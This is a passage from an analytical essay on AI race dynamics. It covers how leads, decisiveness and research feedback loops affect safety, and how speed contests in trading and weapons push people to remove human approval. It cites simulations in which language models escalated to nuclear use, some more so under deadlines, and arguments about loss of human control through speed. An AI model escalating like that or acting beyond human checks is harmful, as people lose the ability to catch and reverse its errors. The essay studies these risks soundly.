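where *m* is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. A state that is 0.1 ahead in score wins 62% of the time if *m* is 5 and 99% of the time if *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns into the one from 2013.

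Emery-Xu and colleagues found that, under most parameter values, more decisive races are at least as dangerous as less decisive ones. When neither state knows the other's capability, the risk always rises with decisiveness unless the risk is zero. When capabilities are public, they prove only that the risk is higher when decisiveness is very high than when it is very low.

The reason is easiest to see when the two states are equally capable and know it. Neither gains by changing its safety when both set it at *s* = 2/(*me*), capped at 1. With enmity (*e*) at 0.5, both states take every precaution as long as *m* is 4 or less. Their safety falls to 0.5 at *m* = 8 and 0.2 at *m* = 20. As *m* rises, the race depends less on luck and more on small leads, so skipping a test does more to improve a state's chances of winning.

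This is consistent with the finding that bigger leads make races safer, because lead and decisiveness are separate quantities. The lead is how far apart the parties are before anyone cuts corners, and decisiveness is how much they gain by cutting them. The table below shows solutions to the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues for public capabilities and an enmity of 0.5.

| Risk of disaster | Decisiveness 8 | Decisiveness 20 |
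|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched | 50% | 80% |
| Lead of 0.2 | 43% | 64% |

The lead makes the race safer at either level of decisiveness. But a change that both created the lead and raised decisiveness from 8 to 20 would increase the risk from 50% to 64%.

A research feedback loop could well make the race more decisive and lead states to believe that it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one and low when researchers must search a wide space of ideas for one that works. Training larger versions of known models looks more like iteration. Emery-Xu and colleagues also think states that expect rapid progress are likely to believe the race is decisive, and in their model those beliefs determine how much safety the states give up.

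Luck also changes the conclusion about information. In one case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with µ = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9, making capabilities public increases the risk only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, openness mainly shows some states that they are too far apart for a race to be worthwhile. Their example is the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were producing missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own missiles. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, compared with its own 40. The launch of the satellite Sputnik, by contrast, showed Americans that the Soviets really were slightly ahead, and President Eisenhower, who had not treated speed as a priority, began to do so.

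### When the follower is desperate

Both models assume, in their basic form, that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed this assumption and found that the race becomes more dangerous as the eventual loser's precautions matter more. This is partly because the loser is usually the weaker party and has cut more corners. Each party also has less reason to be careful, since its own precautions alone no longer determine how safe the outcome is. Assuming that the loser can also cause a disaster seems more realistic for AI, because a model doesn't have to be the best in the world to be dangerous.

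A wide lead may not be reassuring either when the follower is very hostile to the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, lets the laggard deploy a risky technology before learning how to control it. If the states are only moderately hostile, the laggard holds off unless it catches up with the leader. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a larger gap lowers the risk in that model when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. A very hostile laggard with no hope of winning safely can still gamble on deploying the technology before it can control it.

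There is a little evidence about how people behave in this position. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development. The game ran for at least five rounds and then had a one in five chance of ending after each further round, so players did not know when it would end. The experimenters also varied how large the private risk could become. The main finding was that falling behind led players to choose Unsafe. People in a laboratory game are a poor stand-in for a company's board, but the result is a reason to doubt that a feedback loop which leaves one developer far ahead will make the others race less.

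### How three months becomes thirty

Suppose two developers make progress at the same rate and one is three months ahead. When the leader's AI reaches a certain level, the leader's research becomes ten times faster. The follower reaches that level three months later, and by then the leader has made as much progress as it used to make in 30 months.

The leader is still only three months ahead. The follower's research now speeds up as well, and the follower will reach the leader's present position in another three months. But the difference between their two models on any given day has grown, and this matters more if the models are doing something like breaking into computer networks or designing weapons.

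The example generously assumes that research becomes ten times faster, that the follower cannot copy the leader, and that the leader keeps the new system to itself. The next table changes these assumptions one at a time. It shows the gap between the two developers, in months of progress at the old pace, at the moment the follower also gets the speedup.

| What happens | Gap |
|---|---|
| Research does not speed up | 3 months |
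| Research becomes twice as fast | 6 months |
| Research becomes ten times as fast | 30 months |
| Ten times as fast, but the follower steals the system after one month | 12 months |
| Ten times as fast, but the leader sells the system to everyone from the first day | 3 months |

In the theft case, the leader has gained ten months of progress and the follower still has two of its original three months to make up. The last row is more plausible than it may seem, because AI developers earn money by selling access to their models, and a rival can buy that access or hire people who have used the models. To keep its advantage, a leader has to hold back its best model and give up the revenue from selling access to it.

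Developers often use a model internally before selling it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies how this delay affects two competing firms. The longer a firm can hide its progress, the larger the lead it can build before its rival reacts, and the more tempted it is to abandon a cautious pace.

Followers caught up with most earlier inventions by copying them. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives the example of electricity, which made Edison rich but gave his country no lasting advantage. Every developed country now has electricity, and cars and computers followed the same pattern. When the United States built stealth bombers, its rivals had aircraft that were only slightly worse. Alexander thinks AI will be like this too, unless an AI can improve itself so fast that a rival six months behind falls hopelessly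 behind overnight. He doubts this will happen while computing power is the limiting resource.

Computing power also limits the example above, because research depends on experiments, and experiments need chips. Redwood Research guesses that progress would double if research labour became about five times faster. A three-month lead would then produce six months of progress, far short of the 30 in the example. Both developers may also be waiting for chips from the same suppliers, and better research software does not automatically get a developer served first, though money may. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that a firm with more capable models earns more, buys more chips and data, and improves its models further. This effect can widen a lead even if AI never produces an original idea, and they think it is already under way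 at individual companies.

### Whether the leader would spend its lead on safety

In the 2013 model, the amplified lead can lower the risk of disaster. Suppose complete safety sets a developer back by 12 months of progress. A three-month lead is then a *D* of 0.25, and with enmity at 0.5 the risk of disaster is 50%. If research doubles in speed and the lead grows to six months of progress, *D* becomes 0.5 and the risk falls to zero, because the lead is large enough for the leader to take every precaution.

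This result assumes that complete safety still sets the leader back 12 months of progress. Some safety work may not speed up, such as watching how a model behaves over a year of real use. If complete safety means waiting 12 calendar months, a leader whose research runs ten times faster gives up 120 months of progress at the old pace. Its lead is 30 months, so *D* is 0.25, and the risk is 50% again.

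The reassuring result holds only if AI speeds up safety work about as much as it speeds up everything else. That seems plausible for finding bugs or writing tests, but much less so for work that has to wait on the outside world. The model also assumes that teams choose their level of safety once, knowing how large their lead is. A real leader has to decide how careful to be before AI-accelerated research has widened its lead, when a rival is still close behind and caution is most likely to let that rival overtake it.

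### How strong the loop is now

CNA reported that, by Anthropic's own figures, Claude led about a quarter of the company's research and development work in August 2026. That share does not show how much faster the research is going. If AI leads the easiest quarter of the work, the company still has to wait for the rest. METR's finding that Anthropic develops its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier is more relevant to a race, though more chips and staff also contribute to a company's pace.

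Faster progress does not by itself show that the feedback loop between AI and AI research sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the loop to an epidemic, which grows when each patient infects more than one other person. An improvement in AI leads to larger and larger improvements only if it boosts research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one. Below this threshold, progress can still be rapid if developers keep adding large amounts of money and chips. A developer can also cross the threshold before anyone sees progress accelerate.

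Cunningham and colleagues define the threshold in terms of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. They write *A* for the efficiency of a developer's algorithms, meaning how little computing power it needs to train a model of a given ability, and *C* for the capability of the models. Better algorithms give better models, and better models help to find further improvements in algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself, with no extra people or chips, if

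(effect of A on new improvements) + (effect of C on new improvements) × (effect of A on C) > 1

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a 1% gain in efficiency directly raises the flow of new improvements by 0.2%, because researchers can build on what they know. Suppose it also raises capability by 0.5%, and each 1% gain in capability raises the flow by 1.2%. The total effect is 0.2 + 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.8%. Because this is below 1%, growth gradually slows unless the developer adds people or chips. If AI became more useful in research and 1.2 rose to 2, the total would be 1.2% and growth would speed up. In older industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect alone is well below 1%, and keeping up the pace of improvement has taken more and more researchers.

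Cunningham and colleagues apply the condition to real models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures models' capability on a single scale. They calculate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on how much faster engineers at AI companies say they work. Compounded over ten points, 9% would make research 2.4 times as productive, compared with 4 times at 15%.

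They conclude that the loop is currently too weak to sustain itself but appears to be strengthening, and they don't rule out that it will become self-sustaining soon. They call the estimate a rough calculation, and its inputs are also rough. Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from about 1.5 to 10 times a year, partly because some cover only small models or one stage of training. Companies do not publish how they divide their research budgets among staff, experiments and running AI systems. Engineers can also misjudge how much faster they work, and the earlier evidence on software suggests that producing more code doesn't reliably mean finishing more work.

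Progress would not necessarily keep accelerating after AI crossed the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves the parts of research where a computer can check the answer, and then progress stalls on the other parts. For instance, software that already uses half of a chip's computing power can be made at most twice as fast. The acceleration could also be narrow, with AI becoming far better at optimising AI but only slightly better at anything else. That would make a developer look far ahead but might be of little use to its customers or an army.

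AI can widen a developer's lead even when the feedback loop is below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. In the earlier example, doubling the pace of research turned a three-month lead into a six-month one. But the 30-month lead would require a much larger speedup than anyone has measured, so the present loop is better evidence for somewhat wider leads than for one developer pulling far ahead of the rest.

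### Whether it is really an arms race

The models so far describe how carefully developers build AI, assuming that somebody will build it. Katja Grace disputes that assumption in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She sets out an ordinary arms race as a simple game. Building weapons costs 1, and a player who builds while the other does not takes everything the other has, worth 10. Building is the better move whatever the other player does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

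She then adds a 50% chance that building AI destroys everything, whether one player builds or both do. These are one player's expected payoffs:

| | The other builds | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Build** | −6 | −1 |
| **Hold back** | −10 | 0 |

In what Grace calls the safety-or-suicide race, each player's best move is to do whatever the other does, so if both hold back, neither has a reason to start building. With her payoffs, this race occurs when the chance of disaster is between 45% and 90%. Below 45% it becomes the ordinary arms race, and above 90% nobody should build.

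She says the figures are made up, and the most questionable is that extinction is no worse for a player than losing to a rival. Making extinction ten times as bad lowers the first threshold from 45% to about 8%, so a player whose rival is holding back needs to be very confident of avoiding disaster before starting. But the second threshold stays at 90%. Once the other player is building, a player's choice doesn't affect whether the disaster happens, so the size of the disaster makes no difference to that choice.

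*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a general model in which even a very large catastrophe does not restrain a race. The parties share the catastrophe whoever moves first, so it cancels out when each compares moving first with letting a rival do so. Many people instead expect a large enough catastrophe to restrain a race, just as investors usually delay when a mistake would be costly.

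The cancellation holds only if a second builder adds no risk. Suppose the chance of extinction is 60% with one builder and 84% with two, and that extinction counts as −100 and losing the race as −10. A player whose rival is already building then expects −64 from holding back and −85 from joining in, so it should hold back. It is hard to know whether a second project adds much danger, because it might repeat the first one's mistakes exactly or make a different one.

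Restraint can also help a player whose rival refuses to slow down. Grace describes a case in a more detailed model where the rival puts nothing into safety, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and half of what either side learns about safety carries over to the other. In the model, the player's best choice is to work entirely on safety and let the rival win, since that brings the rival halfway to full safety. A secretive or hostile rival might ignore the research, which would change the result.

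Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. Both firms race when the danger is low but not when it is high, and at high danger a leader will stop to let safety catch up even while the follower is still advancing. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can hold, so two identical industries could behave differently depending on what each firm expects of the other.

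In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can do better by racing even when the risk of disaster is uncomfortably high. Suppose that profits grow by 20% a year if both firms race, and by 10% a year if both keep to the pace of safety research. For a constant risk, the formula implies that the firms do better by racing as long as the chance of disaster is below about 10% a year. Firms in the model lose only their future profits in a disaster. They would be more cautious if they also had to bear the harm to everyone else.

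Grace's most recent version of the objection, in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace 2026), separates what people do from what is in their interest. She imagines chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. AI developers may similarly be racing in a situation that does not reward it, like cities competing to be the first to drag a wooden horse through their own gates. The distinction matters to her because people use the supposed race to justify risks to others and to dismiss any attempt at coordination.

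This is a good objection to the claim that a developer has no choice, but it is less reassuring as a prediction of what developers will do. In the simple game with Grace's original payoffs, a player who puts the chance of disaster at 5% will build whatever the other player does. A rival who puts it at 60% would otherwise have held back, but now does better by building too. One confident player is enough to start the race, even if that player is mistaken. Grace's article in Time gives a similar example, in which a crowd stands on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person considers sprinting because he trusts himself to do it more carefully than Bob, who might also be about to sprint. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could reason in the same way and accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because they find falling behind a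 rival unacceptable.

Alexander questions whether falling behind would be so bad. If AI is an ordinary technology, the loser copies it and catches up. If it improves itself overnight, he thinks the winner will probably lose control of it, because there is no time to fix problems between versions. And if the winner keeps control, there would be so much wealth that even an unpleasant victor would have little reason to deprive anyone. In the terms of the 2013 model, he is arguing that enmity should be low. The last step depends heavily on the winner's restraint, and governments that have spent decades preparing for each other's hostility are unlikely to rely on that.

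## Speed contests and harm done before people can respond

The race between AI developers takes months or years. In some other contests, whoever acts a fraction of a second sooner wins, so a party that waits for a person to approve each action is too slow to compete. Each party can then gain by removing human approval, but if they all do, they all lose the protection it gave.

Suppose two firms compete for a trade worth 100. If both have someone check each order, they are equally fast and each wins half the time, and the same is true if neither does. A firm that skips the check always beats one that doesn't, but it makes errors that cost it 30 on average. These are one firm's expected payoffs:

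| | Rival checks | Rival skips the check |
|---|---|---|
| **Check** | 50 | 0 |
| **Skip the check** | 70 | 20 |

Two firms deciding whether to skip a check face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by skipping, whatever its rival does, so both skip and get 20 each instead of the 50 each they would get if both checked. Skipping stops being the better choice only if errors cost the firm more than 50. The firm doesn't count other people's losses, so it would still skip the check even if the same errors cost its customers 200.

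### How harm grows with the reaction lag

Without a person watching, an error may also run for longer. Reaction lag is the time between the start of a harmful action and the moment someone stops or answers it. If the harm continues at a steady rate *r* over a lag *L*, the total is

harm = r × L

A faulty billing program that overcharges customers by $200 a minute takes $12,000 from them in an hour. If staff stop it after 30 minutes, they halve the harm.

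Other kinds of harm feed on themselves. A computer worm spreads from every machine it infects, and falling prices can frighten more people into selling. If the harm starts at rate *h* and grows at rate *g*, the total over the lag is

harm = h(e^(gL) − 1)/g

where *e* is about 2.718. Suppose a worm starts by doing $100 of damage a minute and the rate doubles every ten minutes, which makes *g* about 0.069 per minute. In an hour it does about $91,000 of damage, compared with $6,000 if the rate had stayed at $100. Stopping it after half an hour limits the damage to about $10,000, so halving the lag prevents 89% of the harm.

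Growth also makes the total very sensitive to speed. If the rate doubled every five minutes instead of every ten, the damage after an hour would be nearly $3 million. The formula describes only the early phase, because a worm eventually runs out of computers to infect.

### The race for microseconds

Financial markets are the best place to measure a speed contest, because exchanges record the time of every message. In high-frequency trading, computers buy and sell within small fractions of a second, using programs that have to be fast but not intelligent.

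Much of the contest is over what economists call latency arbitrage. If a share trades at 100 on two exchanges and its price jumps to 101 on one, a firm's offer to sell at 100 may still be open for a moment on the other. Rivals rush to buy at the old price while the firm rushes to cancel. Everybody has the same information, so only speed decides who profits.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the race for speed on the design of the exchanges. Most exchanges use a continuous limit order book, which handles messages one at a time in the order they arrive, so someone is always first, even if all the firms have identical equipment. With *N* equally fast firms, a firm with an outdated offer has a 1/*N* chance of cancelling it before a rival trades on it. If there are ten firms, it loses 90% of the time, even if all ten double their speed.

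Faster equipment therefore gives firms less time to win the prize without making the prize smaller. Budish and colleagues tested this on two investments that track the same index of American shares, a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York. According to a summary by the Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, the median price gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but exploiting one remained just as profitable. People take around 200 milliseconds to react to a signal, so they were already too slow to compete in 2005.

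In 2010, Spread Networks invested $300 million in a cable between New York and Chicago that cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. Faster links soon made it obsolete, as Budish (2023) recounts in *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions*. In the theoretical model, investors ultimately pay for this spending, because firms that offer to trade expect to lose some of these speed races and cover the cost by quoting slightly worse prices to everyone.

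Researchers had trouble measuring the total because ordinary market data record only successful trades and cancellations, not the failed attempts of those who lost each race. For *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained the failed messages too. They used every message about 350 large companies on the London Stock Exchange over nine weeks in 2015, or 2.2 billion in all, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

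For the hundred largest companies, they found an average of 537 races a day in each company's shares, or about one a minute. Most often the winner was ahead by only 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived after the loser's but was processed first because of random variation in the exchange's computers. The races made up about 22% of trading volume, and six firms won 82% of them.

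An average race was worth only about £2, but with 537 races a day in each of a hundred shares, the total came to about £107,000 a day, or roughly 42 pence for every £10,000 traded. Extrapolating to share markets worldwide, Aquilina and colleagues estimate that these races are worth around $5 billion a year. Their alternative assumptions give a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, according to *So, How Do You Measure the High-Frequency Trading Arms Race?*, a summary by the trading technology company Lime. Budish puts the whole arms race at tens of billions of dollars a year.

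Fast trading also has benefits. *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (2021) reviews studies that found it made prices reflect news sooner, made it easier to find someone to trade with and reduced short-term price swings. Aquilina and colleagues agree that the move from trading floors to computers lowered the cost of trading, though most of the fall seems to have come by the mid-2000s. Investors gained a good deal when trades began to take a second instead of a minute, but it is hard to see what they gain from saving another ten microseconds.

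### Frequent batch auctions and their fate

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose that exchanges handle orders in batches instead of one at a time. An exchange would collect all the orders that arrive within a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then hold an auction that sets a single price for every trade.

If one firm is 5 microseconds faster than the rest, it wins every race on a continuous exchange. With auctions every tenth of a second, its advantage matters only if news arrives in the last few microseconds before an auction, when it has time to respond but its rivals don't. That happens about one time in 20,000. Otherwise all the firms can respond before the auction, so the owner of the outdated offer can withdraw it, and anyone who wants to buy has to compete on price.

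Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending latency arbitrage would lower investors' trading costs by 17%. In a letter to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, Budish and colleagues wrote that auctions should also make small, sudden crashes less likely, because more orders would be available to absorb a large sale.

The proposal attracted interest but had little effect on American share trading. In June 2014 Mary Jo White, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), raised the possibility of changing rules that hindered alternatives. Six years later, all 13 American stock exchanges still used the continuous order book, according to *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2020). Some exchanges proposed "speed bumps", which briefly delay certain orders, and regulators ruled on these case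 by case. Aquilina and colleagues found no broad agreement among regulators on what, if anything, to require.

Exchanges have a reason to keep the present design, because they sell trading firms the means to compete on speed, such as faster data feeds and space beside the exchange's computers. An auction would make these products much less valuable.

Still, the design of the remedy is useful beyond finance. It removes the reward for being slightly faster without requiring any firm to slow down while its rivals speed up. One organisation, the exchange, can put it into effect, but many other speed contests have no equivalent organisation.

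### The Flash Crash of May 2010

The cost of the trading race is small and steady. On May 6, 2010, fast trading was involved in much more sudden harm. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the timeline that CFTC and SEC staff published after their investigation.

Prices were already unsteady that afternoon. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are futures whose value follows the S&P 500 index of American shares. The company set the program to sell at a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. An earlier sale of the same size, which involved manual trading and took account of price and time, had taken more than five hours.

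Volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, a program of this kind sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 40,000, the program sells 3,600, although no new buyer has appeared. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes a similar feedback loop, in which high-frequency traders bought for the first nine minutes and then sold heavily for three, and the added volume made the program sell faster.

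By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the price had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes. Buyers' standing orders had dropped to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised, and by 3:08 it had nearly returned to its level before the fall.

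People can't hold a meeting in five seconds, or even work out what has happened. They had set the rule for the pause in advance, and a machine applied it at the speed of the market. The pause probably helped by breaking the feedback loop. Drum (2010), in Mother Jones, quotes the official finding that selling pressure eased during the pause and buyers' interest increased. We can't know how the afternoon would have gone without the pause, but the timing makes an effect very plausible.

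The pause covered only one market. Elsewhere, sell orders kept arriving for shares and funds that had almost no buyers left. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier. Many of these trades came from ordinary investors.

Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the Flash Crash but made it worse by taking the last orders at each price before slower traders could reach them. They favour more use of short trading pauses followed by an auction. An official advisory committee agreed that the five-second pause had worked well but warned it could be too short if important news broke, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

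### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The trading firm Knight Capital had no comparable safeguard when its software failed on August 1, 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure.

Knight had written new code for the system that sent its orders to the exchanges, but a technician forgot to copy it to one of eight servers. That server still held an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The program had once counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete, but a change in 2005 had disconnected the counter. When trading opened at 9:30 a.m., new orders activated the old program, which kept trading after those orders were complete.

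In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The firm ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted stock and had sold $3.15 billion of other stocks that it did not own. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

By the steady-harm formula, Knight lost a little over $10 million for each minute of lag. It would have lost about $50 million if it had stopped the system after five minutes. These figures are approximate because the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight could close its positions.

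The error lasted 45 minutes for several reasons. Knight's system had sent staff 97 automatic e-mails mentioning the error before the market opened, starting at 8:01 a.m., but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Its main tool for monitoring risk relied entirely on a person watching a screen. The tool did not display the limits the person was supposed to enforce, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to repair it while it was running. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused those servers to make the same error.

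Knight already had a limit that could have stopped the losses. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million maximum, but Knight had not connected this limit to any system that could block orders. The positions grew to $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic limit would have taken effect almost at once. The SEC also notes that a second technician could have prevented the episode by checking the installation.

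Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, according to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades during the incident and the price moved by over 10%, so some other investors got much worse prices than they otherwise would have.

Knight and the Flash Crash involved simple programs that did not resemble modern AI agents. They are good evidence that fast automated systems can do great damage before staff understand the problem, but weaker evidence about systems that can detect their own mistakes or work around a limit.

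### Faster weapons and false alarms

Armed forces face a version of the two firms' dilemma. A weapon that has to wait for a person's approval may lose to one that doesn't. In simulated dogfights in 2020, an AI pilot beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five rounds. A leak in 2014 described MonsterMind, a US National Security Agency programme that would respond to a cyberattack automatically. A state that expects a rival to act this quickly has a reason to remove people from its own decisions, even if it would prefer that both sides kept people involved.

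Quick retaliation can sometimes support cooperation by making an attack pointless, but it is dangerous if a country retaliates by mistake. On September 26, 1983, the Soviet early warning system indicated incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack to his superiors. A technical fault had caused the warning.

In a case like this, delay protects people. Suppose two rival states each receive one convincing false alarm a year, and their officers catch 99 out of every 100. A mistaken strike would then happen about once in 50 years. If both states let computers respond automatically, it would happen twice a year. These invented numbers illustrate how much protection a slow person can give when the sensors are unreliable. A mistaken strike could also set off the other side's automatic response, and the two systems could escalate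 to a "flash war" before anyone intervened. A war could not be reversed the way the Flash Crash was, when share prices recovered within an hour.

Several research groups have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see how they behave. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had copies of the same model run all eight countries in each game. Over 14 turns, each country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to a nuclear strike. The games began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models tested escalated in some games, often with little warning. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, a model without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, was the most erratic.

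In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games, but full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. No model chose to give in, although some reduced the level of violence. Most relevant to speed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

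These experiments don't show that an AI system would start a real war. The models were playing a game with nothing at stake, and they were trained on a vast amount of fiction and strategic writing in which crises get worse. The available actions and the wording of the instructions can also change the result. Twenty-one games between three models are too few to estimate rates outside these games.

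A high rate of escalation is also hard to interpret without knowing what people would do in the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices depended on the model and how it was instructed. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, which is a good reason to doubt that such simulations capture how real leaders differ.

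None of these experiments tested whether a state would hand the decision to a model. They suggest that handing it to the models tested would be unwise, but the rival's speed creates the pressure to do so.

### Nights, weekends and closing times

An organisation can have a long reaction lag even if its staff respond instantly while at work, because faults can begin outside working hours. Suppose an AI agent runs all week and its supervisors work from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays. A fault that begins at 5 p.m. on a Friday runs for 64 hours, even if they stop it as soon as they return on Monday.

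If faults are equally likely to begin at any hour, the average lag is about 15 hours. Weekends cover well under half of the week but account for four fifths of this average, because many faults begin then and wait a long time for a response. Long waits matter even more when the harm grows. Damage that doubles every eight hours doubles eight times between Friday evening and Monday morning, so by Monday it is accumulating 256 times as fast as it was on Friday.

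Human organisations mostly avoid this problem because the work stops when the supervisors leave. A clerk who misunderstands an instruction on Friday afternoon makes no further mistakes until Monday. Continuous operation is therefore dangerous mainly when an AI system works longer hours than the people who can correct it. An employer can pay for a night shift, install an automatic stop, or switch the system off in the evening. Switching it off is cheapest, but loses much of the system's benefit.

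Knight Capital had a small accident of this kind in October 2011. One of its trading desks mistakenly kept using data from a weekend test when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It then restricted that system to market hours, among other changes. The SEC criticised it for fixing only the exact problem and not asking whether its other systems could also send faulty orders.

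Closing times can also protect a whole market. American companies usually publish their quarterly results after the stock market closes, as Budish points out, so investors have hours to read them before trading resumes. The overnight close works like a long batch interval, because the exchange collects orders for an opening auction and reading the results a millisecond sooner is worth little.

This protection depends on every exchange closing. If one stays open overnight, it can attract customers who want to trade at once, which gives the others a reason to follow. Cryptocurrency markets already trade around the clock. In November 2024 the SEC approved 24X National Exchange, which planned to trade American shares for 23 hours each weekday, and the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq have announced plans to extend their hours. Trading firms would then need either night staff or programs they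 trust to run unsupervised, and capable AI makes such programs cheaper.

Longer trading hours do have advantages. An investor in Tokyo can trade American shares during the day, and someone who hears bad news at midnight doesn't have to wait until morning to sell. Closing a market also doesn't stop the events that affect prices, so it may only delay a large fall until the market reopens. The case for stopping is stronger for systems that keep causing new harm as long as they run.

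### The argument from loss of control through speed

Some researchers think the same problem could affect civilisation as a whole. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* compares it to driving. A car travels some distance before the driver reacts and some more while it brakes, so even perfect brakes can't prevent a crash if an obstacle appears too late.

The argument is that advancing AI may change technology and society very quickly. People need time to notice problems, understand them and choose a response, so faster change gives them less control. Events could eventually move so fast that people would have almost no influence on them. The conclusion is that a future people do not steer is likely to be bad by their standards.

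AI Impacts distinguishes several kinds of speed that could have this effect. AI systems may act faster than the people they replace, as in the trading examples. Developers may also produce new AI systems faster than earlier inventors produced technologies of similar importance. AI may speed up the invention of other things, such as weapons, and society may change faster in response to technology. AI Impacts quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who worries about the speed of development. If very capable systems arrive soon after the first serious warnings, researchers and governments will have little time to learn from those warnings.

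We can learn little about these slower changes from a 45-minute lag at a trading firm. A new law may take five years to write and pass, but that is a problem only if the harm becomes severe or irreversible in less time.

AI Impacts also lists reasons to doubt the argument. AI may not speed up progress much more than other technologies have. It isn't clear that deliberate steering has done much to keep civilisation going so far. If it hasn't, losing it would matter less, though past luck is a poor reason to give up the ability to respond. The argument also seems to apply to many technologies that turned out fine, so it may not help much in identifying the dangerous ones. Finally, predicting something as extreme as the destruction of humanity requires much stronger evidence than predicting a smaller catastrophe, and the Flash Crash and Knight Capital are evidence only for smaller catastrophes.

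The most important objection is that AI will probably also help people detect problems and respond to them faster. The formula for growing harm supports this objection up to a point. If AI doubles both the starting rate *h* and the growth rate *g* but halves the lag *L*, the total harm stays the same. The worm in the earlier example would start at $200 of damage a minute and double that rate every five minutes, but it would still do about $91,000 of damage in total because defenders would stop it in 30 minutes instead of 60.

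The balance no longer holds if part of the lag cannot shrink. Suppose detection took half of the original hour, and a manager took the other half to decide whether to shut down the network. If AI cuts detection to 15 minutes but the decision still takes 30, the lag is 45 minutes and the damage rises to about $740,000. The defenders could avoid this by letting software make the decision, but they would lose the manager's chance to spot a false alarm.

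How much that loss matters depends on what the automatic response does. If the Chicago exchange pauses trading needlessly, traders lose five seconds. Shutting down a hospital's network by mistake could harm patients, and launching missiles by mistake could kill millions. Automatic responses are therefore most useful where a false alarm does little harm and people can reverse the response.

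## Whether faster reactions make cooperation easier

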